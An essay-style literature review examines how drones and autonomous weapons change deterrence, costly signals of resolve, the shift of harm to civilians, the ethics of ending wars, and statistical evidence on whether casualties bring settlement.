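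Other researchers think presence matters more than this. The doctoral dissertation *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018) argues that nationalism makes even a small force binding on the state that sent it. In *Being There*, Gartzke and Kagotani (2017) find that since the Second World War deterrence has worked better for American allies with a larger share of American capabilities on their own soil, and worse for those with a larger share nearby. Their result fits either view, because a larger share could mean a stronger defence as well as a firmer commitment. Nearly all this evidence concerns whether wars start. Beirut and Mogadishu are partial exceptions, since American involvement ended after American troops were killed there.

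Replacing the Berlin garrison with drones would have removed most of whatever deterrent effect the tripwire had, since destroying them would have killed nobody. If *The Truth About Tripwires* is right, that effect was small, and a drone fleet large enough to blunt an attack might have deterred better than the garrison did. But the fleet would have deterred by lowering the attacker's chance of winning, and would have revealed little about American resolve.

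A deployed drone fleet combines several types of cost, most of them small. The state bought the aircraft years earlier, usually with no particular dispute in mind, and Sterbenz and Trager regard such spending as a sign of general readiness to defend broad interests. Moving the fleet to a border during a crisis and bringing it home are both cheap. While the fleet is there, it raises the state's chance of winning, which ties the state's hands as mobilisation does. The state has also already paid the part of a war's cost that the fleet represents.

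Quek's experiments suggest that even a small cost might make a threat credible if it is reducible, meaning that the sender pays it up front and recovers it by carrying out the threat. In December 2017 Quek told 1,707 American adults about a country that threatens war over a piece of territory, and set the cost of its signal at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Sunk, tying-hands and instalment costs made the threat more believable only at 10, whereas reducible costs did so at 2 as well. However, the participants were members of the public reading about unnamed countries, and Quek told them outright that the sender would recover its money by carrying out its threat, which a real target would have to work out for itself.

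The loss of a drone fleet signals less resolve than the fleet's price suggests, because the owner didn't choose the loss. It chose to put the fleet at risk, which shows only that it was willing to risk that much money. The loss also reduces the owner's chance of winning, which undoes some of the commitment that the deployment created. In the mobilisation example, a fall in that chance from 0.7 back to 0.5 makes backing down the better choice again. The owner can still show resolve afterwards, for instance by sending a second fleet when it has few drones left.

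### Cheap threats against weak and strong targets

Sterbenz and Trager ask what happens to threats when a state acquires autonomous weapons and its target has none. In their account, a challenger that values the prize at *v* is resolved, given its chance of winning *p* and its cost of fighting *c*, if

*p*·*v* − *c* > 0.

A challenger that meets this condition would carry out its threat, and one that doesn't is bluffing. The target has difficulty telling them apart because it can't observe how much the challenger values the prize.

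Autonomous weapons make *c* very small against a weak target, because the challenger can fight with machines alone and the target can't strike the challenger's cities in return. More challengers are then resolved to fight, and the target knows it. The signal needed to rule out the remaining bluffers also shrinks with *c*, so moving drones to the border may be enough to show resolve.

A target that can still bombard the challenger's society keeps *c* high, even if only the challenger has autonomous weapons. Few challengers would be willing to fight such a war, and deploying cheap machines doesn't distinguish those few from the rest. Sterbenz and Trager expect states in this position to keep using tripwires and expensive preparations for war. They also expect a willingness to risk lives to become a stronger signal as battlefield deaths become rarer. In their most extreme case, a confrontation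 between nuclear powers, sending drones would be far too small a sacrifice to show that a government was ready for nuclear war.

A numerical example connects the two results. Suppose *v* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and *p* is 0.5. If war would cost the challenger 0.4, it will fight only if it values the prize above 0.8, so 20 percent of challengers would fight. If machines cut the cost to 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.1 and 90 percent would fight. The cost of a signal that no bluffer would copy also falls from 0.8 to 0.1.

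When the challenger fights the cheap war, the target learns only that it isn't among the 10 percent of challengers that care least about the prize. Of every 100 possible challengers, 90 would fight the cheap war, and 20 of those 90 would also fight the costly one. The target's estimate of the chance that the challenger would fight the costly war rises from 20 percent to about 22 percent. If the challenger had fought a war that cost it 0.3, which only 40 percent of challengers would do, the estimate would have risen to 50 percent.

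The result depends partly on the assumption that *v* is spread evenly. If 60 percent of challengers valued the prize below 0.1 and the rest were spread evenly above that, seeing one fight the cheap war would raise the target's estimate of the chance that it would also fight the costly war from 9 percent to 22 percent. That is a bigger change, but the target would still think a costly fight unlikely. Fighting with machines makes a threat of more machine fighting credible, but it is weak evidence of whether the same government would accept a much costlier war.

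In Sterbenz and Trager's account, a strong state that can win while losing little also risks little by making demands, so its demands in private talks carry less information. Its leaders may stake their reputation for toughness instead, which gives both sides another reason to fight. They may also begin disputes that weren't worth a war before. In the example, this applies to the 70 percent of challengers that value the prize between 0.1 and 0.8.

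### Does cheap force look weak?

Pfundstein Chamberlain, in *Cheap Threats*, argues that the United States struggles to coerce weak states because its threats cost it too little. *Cheap Threats Has Arrived* (2016), her summary of the book, explains that the country cut the cost of using force by relying on a volunteer army and contractors, striking precisely from a distance with aircraft and drones, and borrowing to pay for its wars. She examined American attempts between 1945 and 2007 to change another state's behaviour by threatening force, and found that the United States always followed through when a target refused. Targets therefore have little reason to suspect a bluff. They resist because they expect the United States to carry out its threat and then give up when going further becomes too costly.

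This resembles the numerical example, in which the target believes the threat of a low-cost war but doubts the threat of a high-cost one. But Pfundstein Chamberlain finds no sign that targets judged the United States by how it had acted in past crises. That counts against Sterbenz and Trager's suggestion that strong states will come to rely on reputation.

Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, doubts the book's statistics, which show American threats succeeding 55 percent of the time during the Cold War, when force was costly, and 25 percent of the time afterwards. With only 11 Cold War cases and eight later ones, a gap that large could easily arise by chance. Sechser also thinks three of the Cold War cases should not count as successes. Reclassifying them as failures lowers the Cold War success rate to 27 percent and almost eliminates the gap.

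Two of those three cases concern how a war ended. One is a nuclear threat that the United States supposedly made to China in May 1953 to bring about an armistice in Korea. Sechser finds no evidence that the threat reached Chinese officials, and notes that China made no new concessions. The other is the bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong in December 1972. North Vietnam signed a ceasefire soon afterwards, but on virtually the same terms it had accepted three months earlier. If Sechser is right, neither case shows that a costly threat can end a war.

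Sechser also questions the logic, because if the United States really lost little by using force, it could carry on until it got its way, and a target would have no reason to expect it to give up. His explanation is that the United States loses little in air strikes but still loses a great deal in the long ground operations that could subdue a stubborn government. During the Libyan crisis of 2011, President Obama publicly ruled out sending ground troops, so Muammar Gaddafi knew the limit of American resolve. In Sechser's view, a government that goes to great lengths to protect its soldiers may reveal how much it minds losing them.

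To include this effect in the numerical example, suppose that challengers can send either soldiers or machines, and that half of those who value the prize above 0.8 send soldiers because soldiers are better at holding ground. Of every 100 challengers, 10 then send soldiers, 80 send machines and 10 stay at home. Only 10 of the 80 that send machines would fight the costly war, so a target that sees machines lowers its estimate of the chance that the challenger would fight from 20 percent to 12.5 percent. If every army used machines routinely, the target would learn nothing from the choice and its estimate would return to 22 percent. Sechser's point may therefore weaken as armies automate.

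Some writers are more hopeful about cheap force. Zegart (2014) suggests that cheap drone signals may coerce better than troops on the ground. Sterbenz and Trager agree that low costs create credibility, though they expect states to keep sending costly signals, if less costly ones than before. Much of the disagreement depends on what would make the target give in. If years of drone strikes would be enough, their low cost helps because the sender can sustain them. If the target can sit out the strikes and would yield only to an invasion, the low cost of drones does not make the threat to invade more credible.

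### Showing resolve once the war has begun

Once a war has started, a government has to persuade its enemy that it will keep fighting, and staying in the war is itself a signal. Quek's instalment costs describe this better than a single sunk cost does, because the government loses a little more each month and the enemy has to guess how long it will go on accepting losses.

A government's persistence shows resolve only if a less determined government would have stopped by now. Suppose a month of war fought by soldiers costs 0.02 and brings a 5 percent chance that the enemy gives up the whole prize. As in the war of attrition, a government continues only if that chance is worth more to it than the month's fighting costs, so it must value the prize above 0.4. While these figures stay the same, a government that found last month worthwhile will find this month worthwhile too, and the enemy learns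 nothing new from its persistence. If a failed offensive then cuts the chance to 2.5 percent, only a government that values the prize above 0.8 will continue, and continuing shows that it is among the most determined fifth.

If machines reduce the monthly cost to 0.002, the threshold is 0.04 before the failed offensive and 0.08 after it. Almost any government would carry on, so the enemy's estimate of the chance that it faces a government in the most determined fifth rises only from 20 percent to about 22 percent. The monthly chance of success would have to fall to 0.25 percent before persistence showed as much resolve as it did in the war fought by soldiers.

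Accumulated losses can make a signal stronger by depleting stocks. A robot lost in the first week, when the warehouses are full, costs its owner roughly its price, but losing one of the last hundred also weakens the owner's ability to defend itself. Sending machines into battle should therefore show more resolve late in a war than early on, and more when a country can't replace them. An army whose factories keep pace with its losses may never run low enough for the signal to strengthen in this way.

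The enemy may learn more about a government's resolve from how it funds and builds its machines than from how many it loses. A government that raises taxes to build robots, or turns car plants over to making them, imposes a visible burden on its own people. Quek distinguishes instalments that the sender can't escape from those it could stop paying. By that reasoning, a five-year production contract with heavy cancellation fees is better evidence of resolve than a promise to order robots for five years. But the contract also makes the army stronger, so the enemy may not be able to tell how much it reflects resolve and how much a hope of winning.

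Losing machines probably does less than losing soldiers to tie a leader's hands. A leader who has sent thousands of people to their deaths may find it hard to accept terms that were available at the start. But *The Truth About Tripwires* cites research on long wars finding that public support falls as casualties mount. Falling support would push the leader towards a deal. A leader who has lost only machines feels less of both pressures, and could settle with less embarrassment or carry on with less opposition.

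A government whose machine losses fail to convince the enemy of its resolve can still take a more costly step, such as sending people to the front. Sterbenz and Trager's reasoning implies that this would be an unusually strong signal in a war otherwise fought by machines, and Gartzke's conclusion that robot battles reveal little about resolve also suggests this. The signal would help to end the war only if doubt about resolve was prolonging it. In a war between fully informed states, like the one in Slantchev's model, the soldiers' deaths would give the enemy no new information.

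## Does cheap machine war shift harm to civilians and industry?

A government that can't show resolve by losing machines may try to hurt its enemy more, by bombing factories and power stations or killing civilians. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke argues that automation will push both governments and rebels toward such attacks.

Gartzke argues that war settles disputes because its losses are severe enough to show how much each side will endure. Armies replace soldiers with machines because losing machines matters less to them, so battles between machines reveal little about either side's resolve. On this view, governments then use force more often because they lose less by it, but their wars settle less because each side can doubt that the other would accept serious harm. To force a decision, a side must threaten something the enemy values more than its machines. Gartzke expects civilians to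 become that target because few soldiers will be left on the battlefield.

The claim about frequency is about the decision to use force, while the claims about indecisive wars and civilian targets are about how wars end. Gartzke supports all of them with reasoning and historical parallels, but some steps in the argument are much stronger than others.

### Conquest and coercion

War has to hurt only if it settles a dispute by persuading someone. Gartzke distinguishes coercion, which requires the target's consent, from conquest, which doesn't. A mugger who demands money is using coercion, even if he injures the victim first, because the victim still decides whether to hand it over. A mugger who knocks the victim unconscious and empties their pockets is using conquest. Conquest works for land and property, but a government can't seize another country's policy, so it has to use coercion to change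 it.

If A wants B to leave an alliance, B can still refuse after losing every robot it owns. B's refusal matters much less if A wants a province that A's robots can capture and hold. Organised fighting can then end even if B never signs a treaty.

In the Gulf War of 1991, an American-led coalition bombed Iraq for more than five weeks. Gartzke points out that the bombing wrecked many of Saddam Hussein's palaces but did not compel him to leave Kuwait. This supports Gartzke's view that destroying equipment from a distance is a poor way to coerce a determined government. Coalition ground forces then drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in about four days, which shows that a side with limited territorial aims may be able to achieve them by force without coercing the enemy government.

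Robots could make conquest more attractive. Gartzke thinks that governments lost interest in it partly because occupation takes so many people, and that cheap ground robots could do much of the patrolling. Some wars between machines would then end more decisively than the wars they replaced, which is in tension with his general prediction that such wars will be indecisive. But holding territory against a hostile population is harder than capturing it, and Gartzke said in a January 2020 talk that being good at modern warfare goes along with being bad at occupation.

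Losses also matter less when the two sides disagree only about who is stronger, because a battle can reveal that even if neither side much minds what it lost. The prediction of indecisive wars therefore applies best to disputes in which one side must consent to a change and neither knows how much loss the other will tolerate.

### War by computer and war by robot

In the *Star Trek* episode "A Taste of Armageddon" (1967), a simulated war kills people but leaves every building standing. It therefore reveals the two sides' resolve but not their capability, the opposite of a war between robots.

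Gartzke doesn't believe the two planets' agreement to fight by computer would last. A planet that kept its most useful citizens out of the execution booths would be better off than one that obeyed, and nobody could enforce the deal. The planets would also quarrel over the program, because its assumptions decide how many people each loses. Each would try to hack or manipulate the simulation, and they might fight a real war over how the simulation should work. If they could agree on everything in the program, Gartzke argues, they would already agree about how a war would go and could settle without killing anyone.

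That last point is the weakest, because people can accept a procedure without knowing its result, as companies do in arbitration. The planets might agree on how many citizens each would lose every year and still not know which government would give in first.

Cheating is a more serious problem, and it applies equally to robots. Suppose A and B agree to let a battle between their machines decide a dispute, and B loses. B then has a strong incentive to break the agreement and attack something else, such as A's cities. Gartzke concludes that fighting stays confined to machines only if neither side is willing to attack other targets, and the side losing the robot battle has the most to gain from attacking them.

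Fear of retaliation can sometimes maintain such a limit without trust. Britain and Germany both had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, and neither used it against the other's cities. Two automated powers might spare each other's civilians for the same reason, especially if each could still devastate the other's society, as in Sterbenz and Trager's case of mutual vulnerability. That would limit the harm but also leave both sides without the means of coercion that Gartzke thinks they need to end the war.

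### When only one side has robots

Gartzke expects human fighters to avoid open battle with an army of machines. They would probably lose, and winning would achieve little because the enemy would replace its machines. Instead, they would try to outlast the enemy and target its leaders, supply lines, allies and civilians. Such wars would therefore last longer and spread to new places.

The decision to send machines also gives the human fighters some encouragement, because it suggests that their enemy minds casualties and perhaps joined the war only because it could risk few of its own people. If so, a fairly small number of deaths might persuade it to leave. Gartzke's example is Mogadishu in 1993, where President Clinton decided to withdraw after the forces of the Somali warlord Mohamed Farah Aidid killed 18 Americans.

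Those 18 Americans were soldiers, but attacks on civilians can have the opposite effect. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, most of them civilians, and the United States responded by invading Afghanistan and staying for almost twenty years. An attack on a distant power's civilians can turn a marginal interest into a vital one. The attack then raises the enemy's resolve as well as its costs, and the war may last longer.

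*The drawbacks of drones* (Gartzke and Walsh, 2022) tests more directly whether drones push violence towards civilians. It finds that American strikes that killed militants in Pakistan led to more terrorist attacks on civilians in cities, and did not reduce attacks on government targets. Civilian deaths from the strikes had no discernible effect on terrorism, which counts against the common explanation that militants were avenging those deaths or recruiting from angry families. Gartzke and Walsh argue that the strikes drove militants into cities, where they didn't know the terrain and the government was stronger, so they turned to easier targets.

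This fits the prediction that harm will move to civilians, but it supports only part of the theory. The victims were in Pakistan, so killing them was an indirect way of hurting the United States, and harm moved to civilians more because of where militants could operate than because they were looking for new ways to coerce Washington. The study measures attacks during a campaign and doesn't show whether they brought a settlement closer.

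*Do armed drones counter terrorism or are they counterproductive* finds that between 2001 and 2019, drone programmes in the eighteen countries that had armed drones were associated with significant reductions in the terrorism those countries experienced. Both results can be true, because drones might make their owner's territory safer while making life more dangerous for civilians near the targets. But the eighteen-country study is a reason to doubt that weaker opponents usually manage to bring the war back to the country that sends the drones.

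Civilians can also suffer when the weaker side's targets stay the same. In *Drone geographies*, Gregory describes remote warfare as transferring virtually all the risk to populations overseas. On this account, the state with the drones shifts the danger by choosing to fight from a distance, whether or not its opponent retaliates.

One-sided automation is less certain to make wars more frequent than Gartzke's headline claim suggests. He also argues that weaker opponents should concede without fighting when everyone can see that the machines will win. Meanwhile, the stronger state can justify fighting over matters that once weren't worth a soldier's life. The result could be peace in some places and new fighting in others. Gartzke said in the 2020 talk that the biggest effect may be a rise in grey-zone conflict, meaning hostile acts short of open war.

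In *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War*, Di Nucci argues from the Obama administration's policies that international relations and domestic politics may matter more than concern for soldiers' lives in explaining why drones make force easier to use. If so, the number of soldiers kept out of danger would be a poor guide to how often governments will use force. Both explanations concern the start of fighting, and either is compatible with indecisive wars.

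### When both sides have robots

Gartzke's main historical parallel for a war between two automated armies is the Allied bombing campaign of the Second World War. Britain and the United States invested in heavy bombers partly to limit casualties by avoiding another trench war. They hoped to hit military targets precisely, but their crews rarely could, and both air forces ended up bombing built-up areas. This killed very large numbers of civilians, so the bombers helped to increase casualties.

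The parallel is weaker than it looks. The Allies bombed whole cities partly because their bombs missed smaller targets, a problem that precision weapons have greatly reduced. The Allies also had millions of soldiers in the field, so a shortage of human targets on the battlefield can't explain their choice. Gartzke himself notes that medieval armies often raided villages because enemy troops were behind walls or able to fight back. Russia is striking Ukrainian civilians, and both countries are striking each other's industry, in a war that still has large numbers of soldiers at the front.

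Armies attack civilians with or without robots. Gartzke's theory holds only if such attacks become more common as soldiers become harder to reach, even when the stakes are similar. Past bombing campaigns can't show this. An automated army also still has operators, technicians and commanders, and an enemy that can find them can attack them before it turns to civilians.

Gartzke also expects the winner of a robot battle to capture or destroy the loser's industry, because otherwise the loser can build more machines and resume the war. When armies depend on human recruits, a victor may try to weaken an enemy permanently by driving out or killing its population, and Gartzke attributes some ethnic cleansing and forced migration partly to that motive. A victor over a robot army would have less reason to target the population. An attacker could in principle destroy factories without killing anyone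 if robots also staffed them.

Destroying industry helps end a war in a way that killing civilians does not, because it reduces the loser's ability to recover and break a ceasefire later. Gartzke thinks it would often not be enough, though, because a country that can't build another robot can still refuse the winner's demands. Present-day factories also employ people and share power grids with homes and hospitals, so attacking industry often means attacking civilians too.

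Gartzke's account may also exaggerate how often the winner would need to carry out such attacks. Once B has lost its robots, both sides can see that B's people are less protected. Gartzke accepts in a footnote that the losing side should concede when it understands that its enemy is willing to impose enough costs to make it concede eventually. A can then end the war by threatening such attacks rather than carrying them out.

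Suppose A and B are fighting over territory worth 1. Before a decisive robot battle, A has a 0.5 chance of winning the war and B expects further fighting to cost it 0.05, so B will concede up to 0.55. The battle raises A's chance to 0.8. If B is sure that A would never harm its civilians, B's expected cost stays at 0.05 and it will concede up to 0.85. If the battle has left B's cities open to attack and raised its expected cost to 0.2, B will concede all of the territory. In this invented example, the danger to civilians adds 0.15 to what B will concede, while the change in capability adds 0.30.

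The threat works only if B believes A would carry it out. A government that automated its army because it disliked casualties may hesitate to massacre civilians, especially if B can still retaliate. B might also expect A to attack its people even if B signs a settlement, in which case B would gain nothing by conceding. A robot victory is therefore most likely to bring a settlement when the winner can hurt the loser badly and can convincingly promise not to if the loser settles.

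### How cheap are machine losses?

The claim that machine losses don't settle wars assumes that those losses are small relative to the stakes. Richard Cobden, the nineteenth-century British free-trade campaigner, expected the destruction of property to end wars quickly. In a passage that Gartzke quotes, Cobden predicted, without mentioning deaths, that the "immense consumption of material" in a war between great nations would soon bring them to reason or exhaust their resources.

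The First World War consumed far more material than Cobden likely imagined, yet it lasted more than four years. Exhaustion helped to end it. Gartzke credits the British blockade with eventually starving Germany into submission, but hunger is a human cost, so the blockade doesn't show that losing equipment would have been enough to end the war. Cobden seems to have been right that industrial war can exhaust a country, but to have underestimated how long that would take.

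Japan is Gartzke's main evidence against relying on material destruction. By 1945 the United States had destroyed much of Japanese industry, yet Japan's leaders kept preparing to resist an invasion, and Gartzke argues that only the atomic bombs changed their plans. But American incendiary raids had already killed enormous numbers of Japanese civilians without producing a surrender, and the Soviet Union declared war on Japan between the two atomic attacks. The case shows that a government can endure extraordinary material losses, but it is much weaker evidence that killing civilians succeeds where destroying equipment fails.

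Machines can also become too valuable to lose. The British and German battle fleets spent most of the First World War in port because neither country wanted to risk them, and Gartzke suggests that automated forces could become equally critical to a state's survival. That might protect civilians by deterring war, or it might lead governments to hold their machines back and return to fighting with soldiers. Either outcome would weaken the premise that armies automate because machines are expendable.

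At the other extreme, a government that barely cares about a dispute may give up after losing some equipment, so Gartzke accepts that "killing machines" will sometimes be enough to end one. His argument is strongest for wars between these extremes, where the stakes are high enough that losing a fleet of robots matters little and the fleet is cheap enough to replace.

### When should a war without deaths end?

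Philosophers worry about cheap machine war for a different reason. They ask when a government ought to stop fighting, which may have little to do with when it actually does. In *Ending Wars*, Moellendorf (2015) treats the ethics of ending a war as separate from the ethics of starting one, because a war that looked justified at the start can become too costly or lose its chance of success.

Moellendorf describes a war whose just aim is worth at most 10,000 killings. The war goes worse than anyone could reasonably have expected, and when it is 90 percent complete, 10,000 people are already dead. Finishing it would mean killing another 1,000. Some philosophers would ask only whether the last tenth of the aim is worth 1,000 deaths. Moellendorf objects that a government could use this rule to justify one more round of killing again and again, with no limit on the total. An essay from the Carnegie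 Council likewise warns that ignoring the harm already done would let governments continue a failing war almost without limit, though it accepts that exceeding the original limit can sometimes achieve a significant moral good.

A war between machines might never come near the limit of 10,000 deaths. At 50 deaths a year, it would take 200 years to get there. Tragbar, in *The Challenge of Autonomous Weapons for War Termination* (2025), worries that such a "clean" war would become a technological war of attrition. How long it lasted would then depend on the availability and price of autonomous weapons rather than on the war's moral harm, and perhaps only rich states could afford to fight this way.

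Tragbar is right that a limit based on deaths does little when hardly anyone dies, but Moellendorf's account contains other limits. In an earlier article, *Jus ex Bello* (2008), Moellendorf argued that a war can become unjust to continue because it is no longer likely to succeed, and a deadlocked robot war could fail that test even with no casualties. Moellendorf also argued there that the other uses of a war's resources matter morally, since the money might have helped some of the billions of people living in abject poverty. On that view, a government may be wrong to fund another year of robot fighting even if it can easily afford to.

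A low death toll doesn't entitle a government to kill more people later. Moellendorf imagines a government that is halfway through a war and has carried out only 20 percent of the killings it is permitted, with no reason to expect the second half to be harder. Carrying out the other 80 percent would stay within the limit, but most of those killings would be unnecessary and therefore wrong. The same reasoning applies to a government that has fought with machines, with few deaths so far, and is considering attacks on cities to finish the war.

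Moellendorf's later work gives such a government a further reason for restraint. *Two Conceptions of the Proportionality Budget for Jus Ex Bello* (2023) compares two proportionality limits, one that simply weighs a war's benefits against its harms and one that the government could justify to the people who might suffer and die. Moellendorf argues that the second is stricter, including about whether to continue a war. If the fighting moves from a battlefield full of robots to a city, the government owes that justification to the city's residents.

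Tragbar's worry applies most clearly if machine war spares human lives. If Gartzke is right that it won't, civilians will die instead of soldiers, and the moral burden of war will return. A government that counted only its own soldiers' deaths could miss that burden entirely, and would have no casualties of its own to make it stop fighting.

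## Statistics of past wars: do casualties bring settlement?

People who worry that machines will prolong wars assume that soldiers' deaths help to end them. Political scientists have tested this assumption on wars fought by people, with mixed results. Deaths seem to hasten settlement in some wars, but the most direct measurements show a small or uncertain effect, and recent victories and defeats better predict whether talks will succeed. The studies below concern how wars end. Research on public support for wars is less direct evidence, because an unpopular war can go on for years.

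### Which battle is the last?

Ramsay used a US Army dataset to study 379 battles from 15 twentieth-century wars, from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 to Israel's 1982 war in Lebanon. Ramsay split the larger wars into pairs of opponents, for a total of 35 pairs, and examined why the fighting between each pair ended after one battle and not another. Theories of war termination differ on both the direction and the shape of the relationships between battlefield events and the end of fighting, so Ramsay used a statistical method that fits a smooth curve to the data instead of assuming a straight line.

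If casualties end wars by coercion, a war should be more likely to end when one side is losing a much larger share of its troops than the other. If A has lost 40 percent of the troops it sent into battle and B has lost 10 percent, Ramsay's main estimate is that this 30-point gap raises the chance that a given battle is the last by less than 3 percentage points, and the true effect could be zero. The estimate roughly doubles and becomes statistically significant when Ramsay leaves out the Arab-Israeli wars, but it almost disappears without the Second World War. Most of the study's other results are more robust to such checks.

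This is a narrow test of coercion because it measures only the gap between the two sides' losses. That gap is zero whether both armies have lost 40 percent of their troops or neither has lost anyone. In the bargaining model, heavy losses on both sides should make a deal easier because they raise both sides' expected costs, but a measure of unequal losses can't detect that effect.

Theories based on information make different predictions depending on what the two sides are learning. If they are learning who is stronger, each further day of battle should bring them closer to a deal. If they are learning who is more determined, wars should often end early, when bluffing governments drop out, and the remaining wars should be hard to stop. Ramsay's results look more like the second pattern. The chance of an ending rises over the first 30 or 40 days of battle and then falls for a long stretch.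 After 250 to 300 days it is lower than at the first battle, and it rises steeply only at the longest durations, perhaps because one side is exhausted.

If many wars have ended early because fighting showed which side was less determined, and losing machines reveals little about determination, then automation would weaken the mechanism that Ramsay's evidence supports best. That would make short machine wars less likely.

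But other processes could produce the same curve. Any mixture of easy and hard disputes will show a falling rate of endings, since the easy ones end first, whether or not anyone was bluffing. Governments also acquire new secrets during a long war, such as new weapons or plans, so learning about strength needn't bring them steadily closer together. When Ramsay allows for fixed differences between wars and decades, the curve keeps its shape but is no longer statistically significant by the usual standard.

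Shocking defeats matter less to ending wars than military historians tend to suppose. Ramsay compared each battle's losses with the trend up to that point and estimated that the most surprising results raised the chance of the war ending from about 8 percent to 25 percent, but the effect was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Luck can decide a single battle, so a sensible government might not change its mind about the whole war because of one.

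The balance of battles won and lost had a clearer effect. Wars were less likely to end while the side that started them was winning more battles than it lost, and more likely to end when it was losing. Ramsay suggests that an attacker keeps fighting as long as the war goes as it hoped. Wars between evenly matched opponents were also unusually likely to end. This was unexpected, because the simplest theory predicts that a much stronger side will finish a war quickly. The predicted pattern did partly appear in wars that involved no democracy.

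The dataset covers mostly Western and Israeli wars. It omits the Sino-Vietnamese War and several others, and it records Vietnam as a single battle, which Ramsay dropped. It also has no naval battles, so its last battle of the Russo-Japanese War is Mukden, not the Japanese naval victory at Tsushima two months later. This omission matters here because a sunk fleet is the closest older equivalent to a large loss of machines, though thousands of sailors usually died with it. The study also counts the last battle between two opponents as an ending however the war ended, so Germany's defeat of France in 1940 counts, though it was hardly a settlement that casualties had made acceptable to both sides.

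### Sustained losses and sudden ones

*Learning from the Battlefield* (Weisiger 2016) studies deaths instead of battles, using new data on when each participant in an interstate war lost its soldiers. Settlement was more likely after more extensive fighting, and governments were more likely to make concessions when their battlefield results had worsened. Short spikes in a war's intensity did not make settlement more likely.

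This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of coercion, in which one terrible month should make a government negotiate. It fits better with slow learning, in which leaders discount one bad month but not a long run of them. On this evidence, killing enemy soldiers faster would bring a settlement closer only if it were sustained.

Sometimes a country accepts that a war is going badly only after its leader changes. *Learning from the Battlefield* finds that new leaders with no political ties to the leader in power when the war began are more likely to take over when the war is going badly, and more likely to end it once they do. This happens especially in autocracies. A leader whose army had lost only robots might face less pressure to leave office, which would close off this route to peace, although repeated losses of territory could still force the leader out.

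This result is in some tension with Ramsay's finding that long-running wars become harder to end. The two studies measure fighting differently, one by deaths and the other by days of battle, and they cover different sets of wars. In both, a single dramatic event has little effect.

Another difficulty is that the bloodiest wars may last because of problems that casualties don't solve. *Logics of War* (Weisiger 2013) studies 103 interstate wars since the Napoleonic era. Half of them lasted about four months or less. The 10 percent that were both long and intense account for 86 percent of all battle deaths, and Weisiger argues that commitment problems explain most of these wars. A government that fears its own decline won't accept a deal that lets its rival keep gaining power.

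Nobody can observe that fear directly across two centuries, so Weisiger used changes in relative power during the ten years before each war as a proxy. If state A was twice as strong as state B a decade before the war and only equal to it on the eve of war, the shift scores 0.5, while no change scores 0. The measure of power combines military size and spending, population, iron and steel production, and energy use. The proxy misses some fears, such as Britain's concern before the Crimean War that Russia would one day take Constantinople, and it gives high scores to a few wars in which nobody seems to have worried about decline.

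Large shifts nonetheless go with much longer wars that more often end in conquest. Weisiger's model predicts that a typical war following a small shift will reach a settlement in about three months, while fewer than a quarter of wars following a large shift will settle within two years. The chance that a war ends in conquest instead of a settlement rises from just over 5 percent to more than 50 percent.

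Weisiger measured the intensity of fighting as the rate of battle deaths relative to population. Across all the wars, more intense fighting did not reliably bring faster settlement. It was associated with faster settlement when power had been stable before the war, and with slower settlement when power had shifted a lot. In a war with an average shift, the two effects nearly cancel.

Even that result is tentative, because both parts of it are statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, not the usual 5 percent. If it is right, replacing soldiers with machines would delay peace most in wars driven by doubt about strength or resolve. It might make less difference in wars over a shift in power, which heavy casualties weren't bringing to a settlement anyway.

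### When fighting leads to talks

A war can stop being worth fighting long before the belligerents sign an agreement, so the timing of negotiations is useful evidence. *Words of War* (Min 2025) records every known period of negotiation in 92 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003, along with 1,708 battles. The belligerents were negotiating on 17 percent of the days they were at war. Only 49 of the 189 periods of negotiation ended the war.

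Min argues that casualties are a poor measure of what can be learned from the battlefield. Leaders often choose to accept heavy losses for an objective they think is worth it, so a high death toll needn't mean that anything has gone wrong. Casualty figures are also unreliable, with estimates for the 1945 battle of Manila ranging from 100,000 to 500,000. Min instead recorded who won each battle, usually judging by who held the fort, city or hill afterwards, and calculated how far the previous 60 days of battles had favoured one side.

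Before 1945, each additional recent net victory made talks about 15 percent more likely to begin and made talks already under way about 27 percent more likely to produce a settlement. A recent lead of three victories therefore roughly doubled the chance that ongoing talks would produce a settlement, compared with an equal number of victories on each side. The balance of victories over the whole war mattered much less than recent results.

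After 1945, belligerents held talks on 28 percent of war days, compared with 11 percent before. Min attributes this to the United Nations and the other institutions, laws and professional mediators that appeared after the Second World War, which made it easier for outsiders to press governments into negotiating. The start of talks no longer depended reliably on the fighting, but their success still did. Each net victory more than doubled the chance that talks would end in a settlement, although the true increase could be anywhere from 18 percent to a factor of four.

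Third parties prompted 23 percent of the talks before 1945 and 67 percent afterwards. A day of talks multiplied the chance of the war ending by nearly 12 when the belligerents had sought the talks themselves, but by about 3 when outsiders had pushed for them. Min's explanation is that outside pressure makes it easy to talk insincerely, for instance to gain time or to look reasonable.

Governments tend to ask for talks when they are already close to accepting a deal, so those talks should succeed more often whatever mediators do. Their higher success rate is therefore not evidence that outsiders do harm. Min's coding strengthens this pattern. President Theodore Roosevelt mediated the end of the Russo-Japanese War, but Min counts those talks as the belligerents' own because Japan had quietly asked for his help. Min also tests whether third parties choose hopeless cases, and finds that their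 efforts since 1945 cluster early in wars and are no more common in wars over the gravest issues. That weakens the objection, but it doesn't show how the same governments would have behaved if left alone.

These results apply to machine warfare more readily than death counts do, since a captured city changes hands whether soldiers or robots take it. A one-sided campaign fought by robots might therefore still help talks succeed. But if a pause in the fighting lets factories replace lost machines, a government has another reason to negotiate without intending to settle.

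The battle data also have limitations. Min gives every battle equal weight, and nearly half of them come from the two world wars. The German capture of Kiev in 1941 counts as a German victory, although the time it took helped the Soviet Union prepare Moscow's defences.

### From deaths to public opinion

Casualties might also end wars through domestic politics, as voters turn against the war and their leaders respond. Most work on this starts from John Mueller's research on American opinion during the Korean and Vietnam wars. He found that support fell by about 15 percentage points each time total American casualties grew tenfold, so it fell as much between 1,000 and 10,000 casualties as between 10,000 and 100,000. In a passage reproduced in *Mueller on Iraq*, he attributes this to reluctant supporters leaving early, while the more committed ones who remain are slow to change their minds.

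Taken literally, the formula means that an army with a tenth of the casualties would keep 15 points more support at the same stage of a war. Sparing the first few hundred soldiers would also preserve more support per life than sparing later ones. These estimates extrapolate from two American wars, and nobody knows how the public would react to a long war with almost no casualties.

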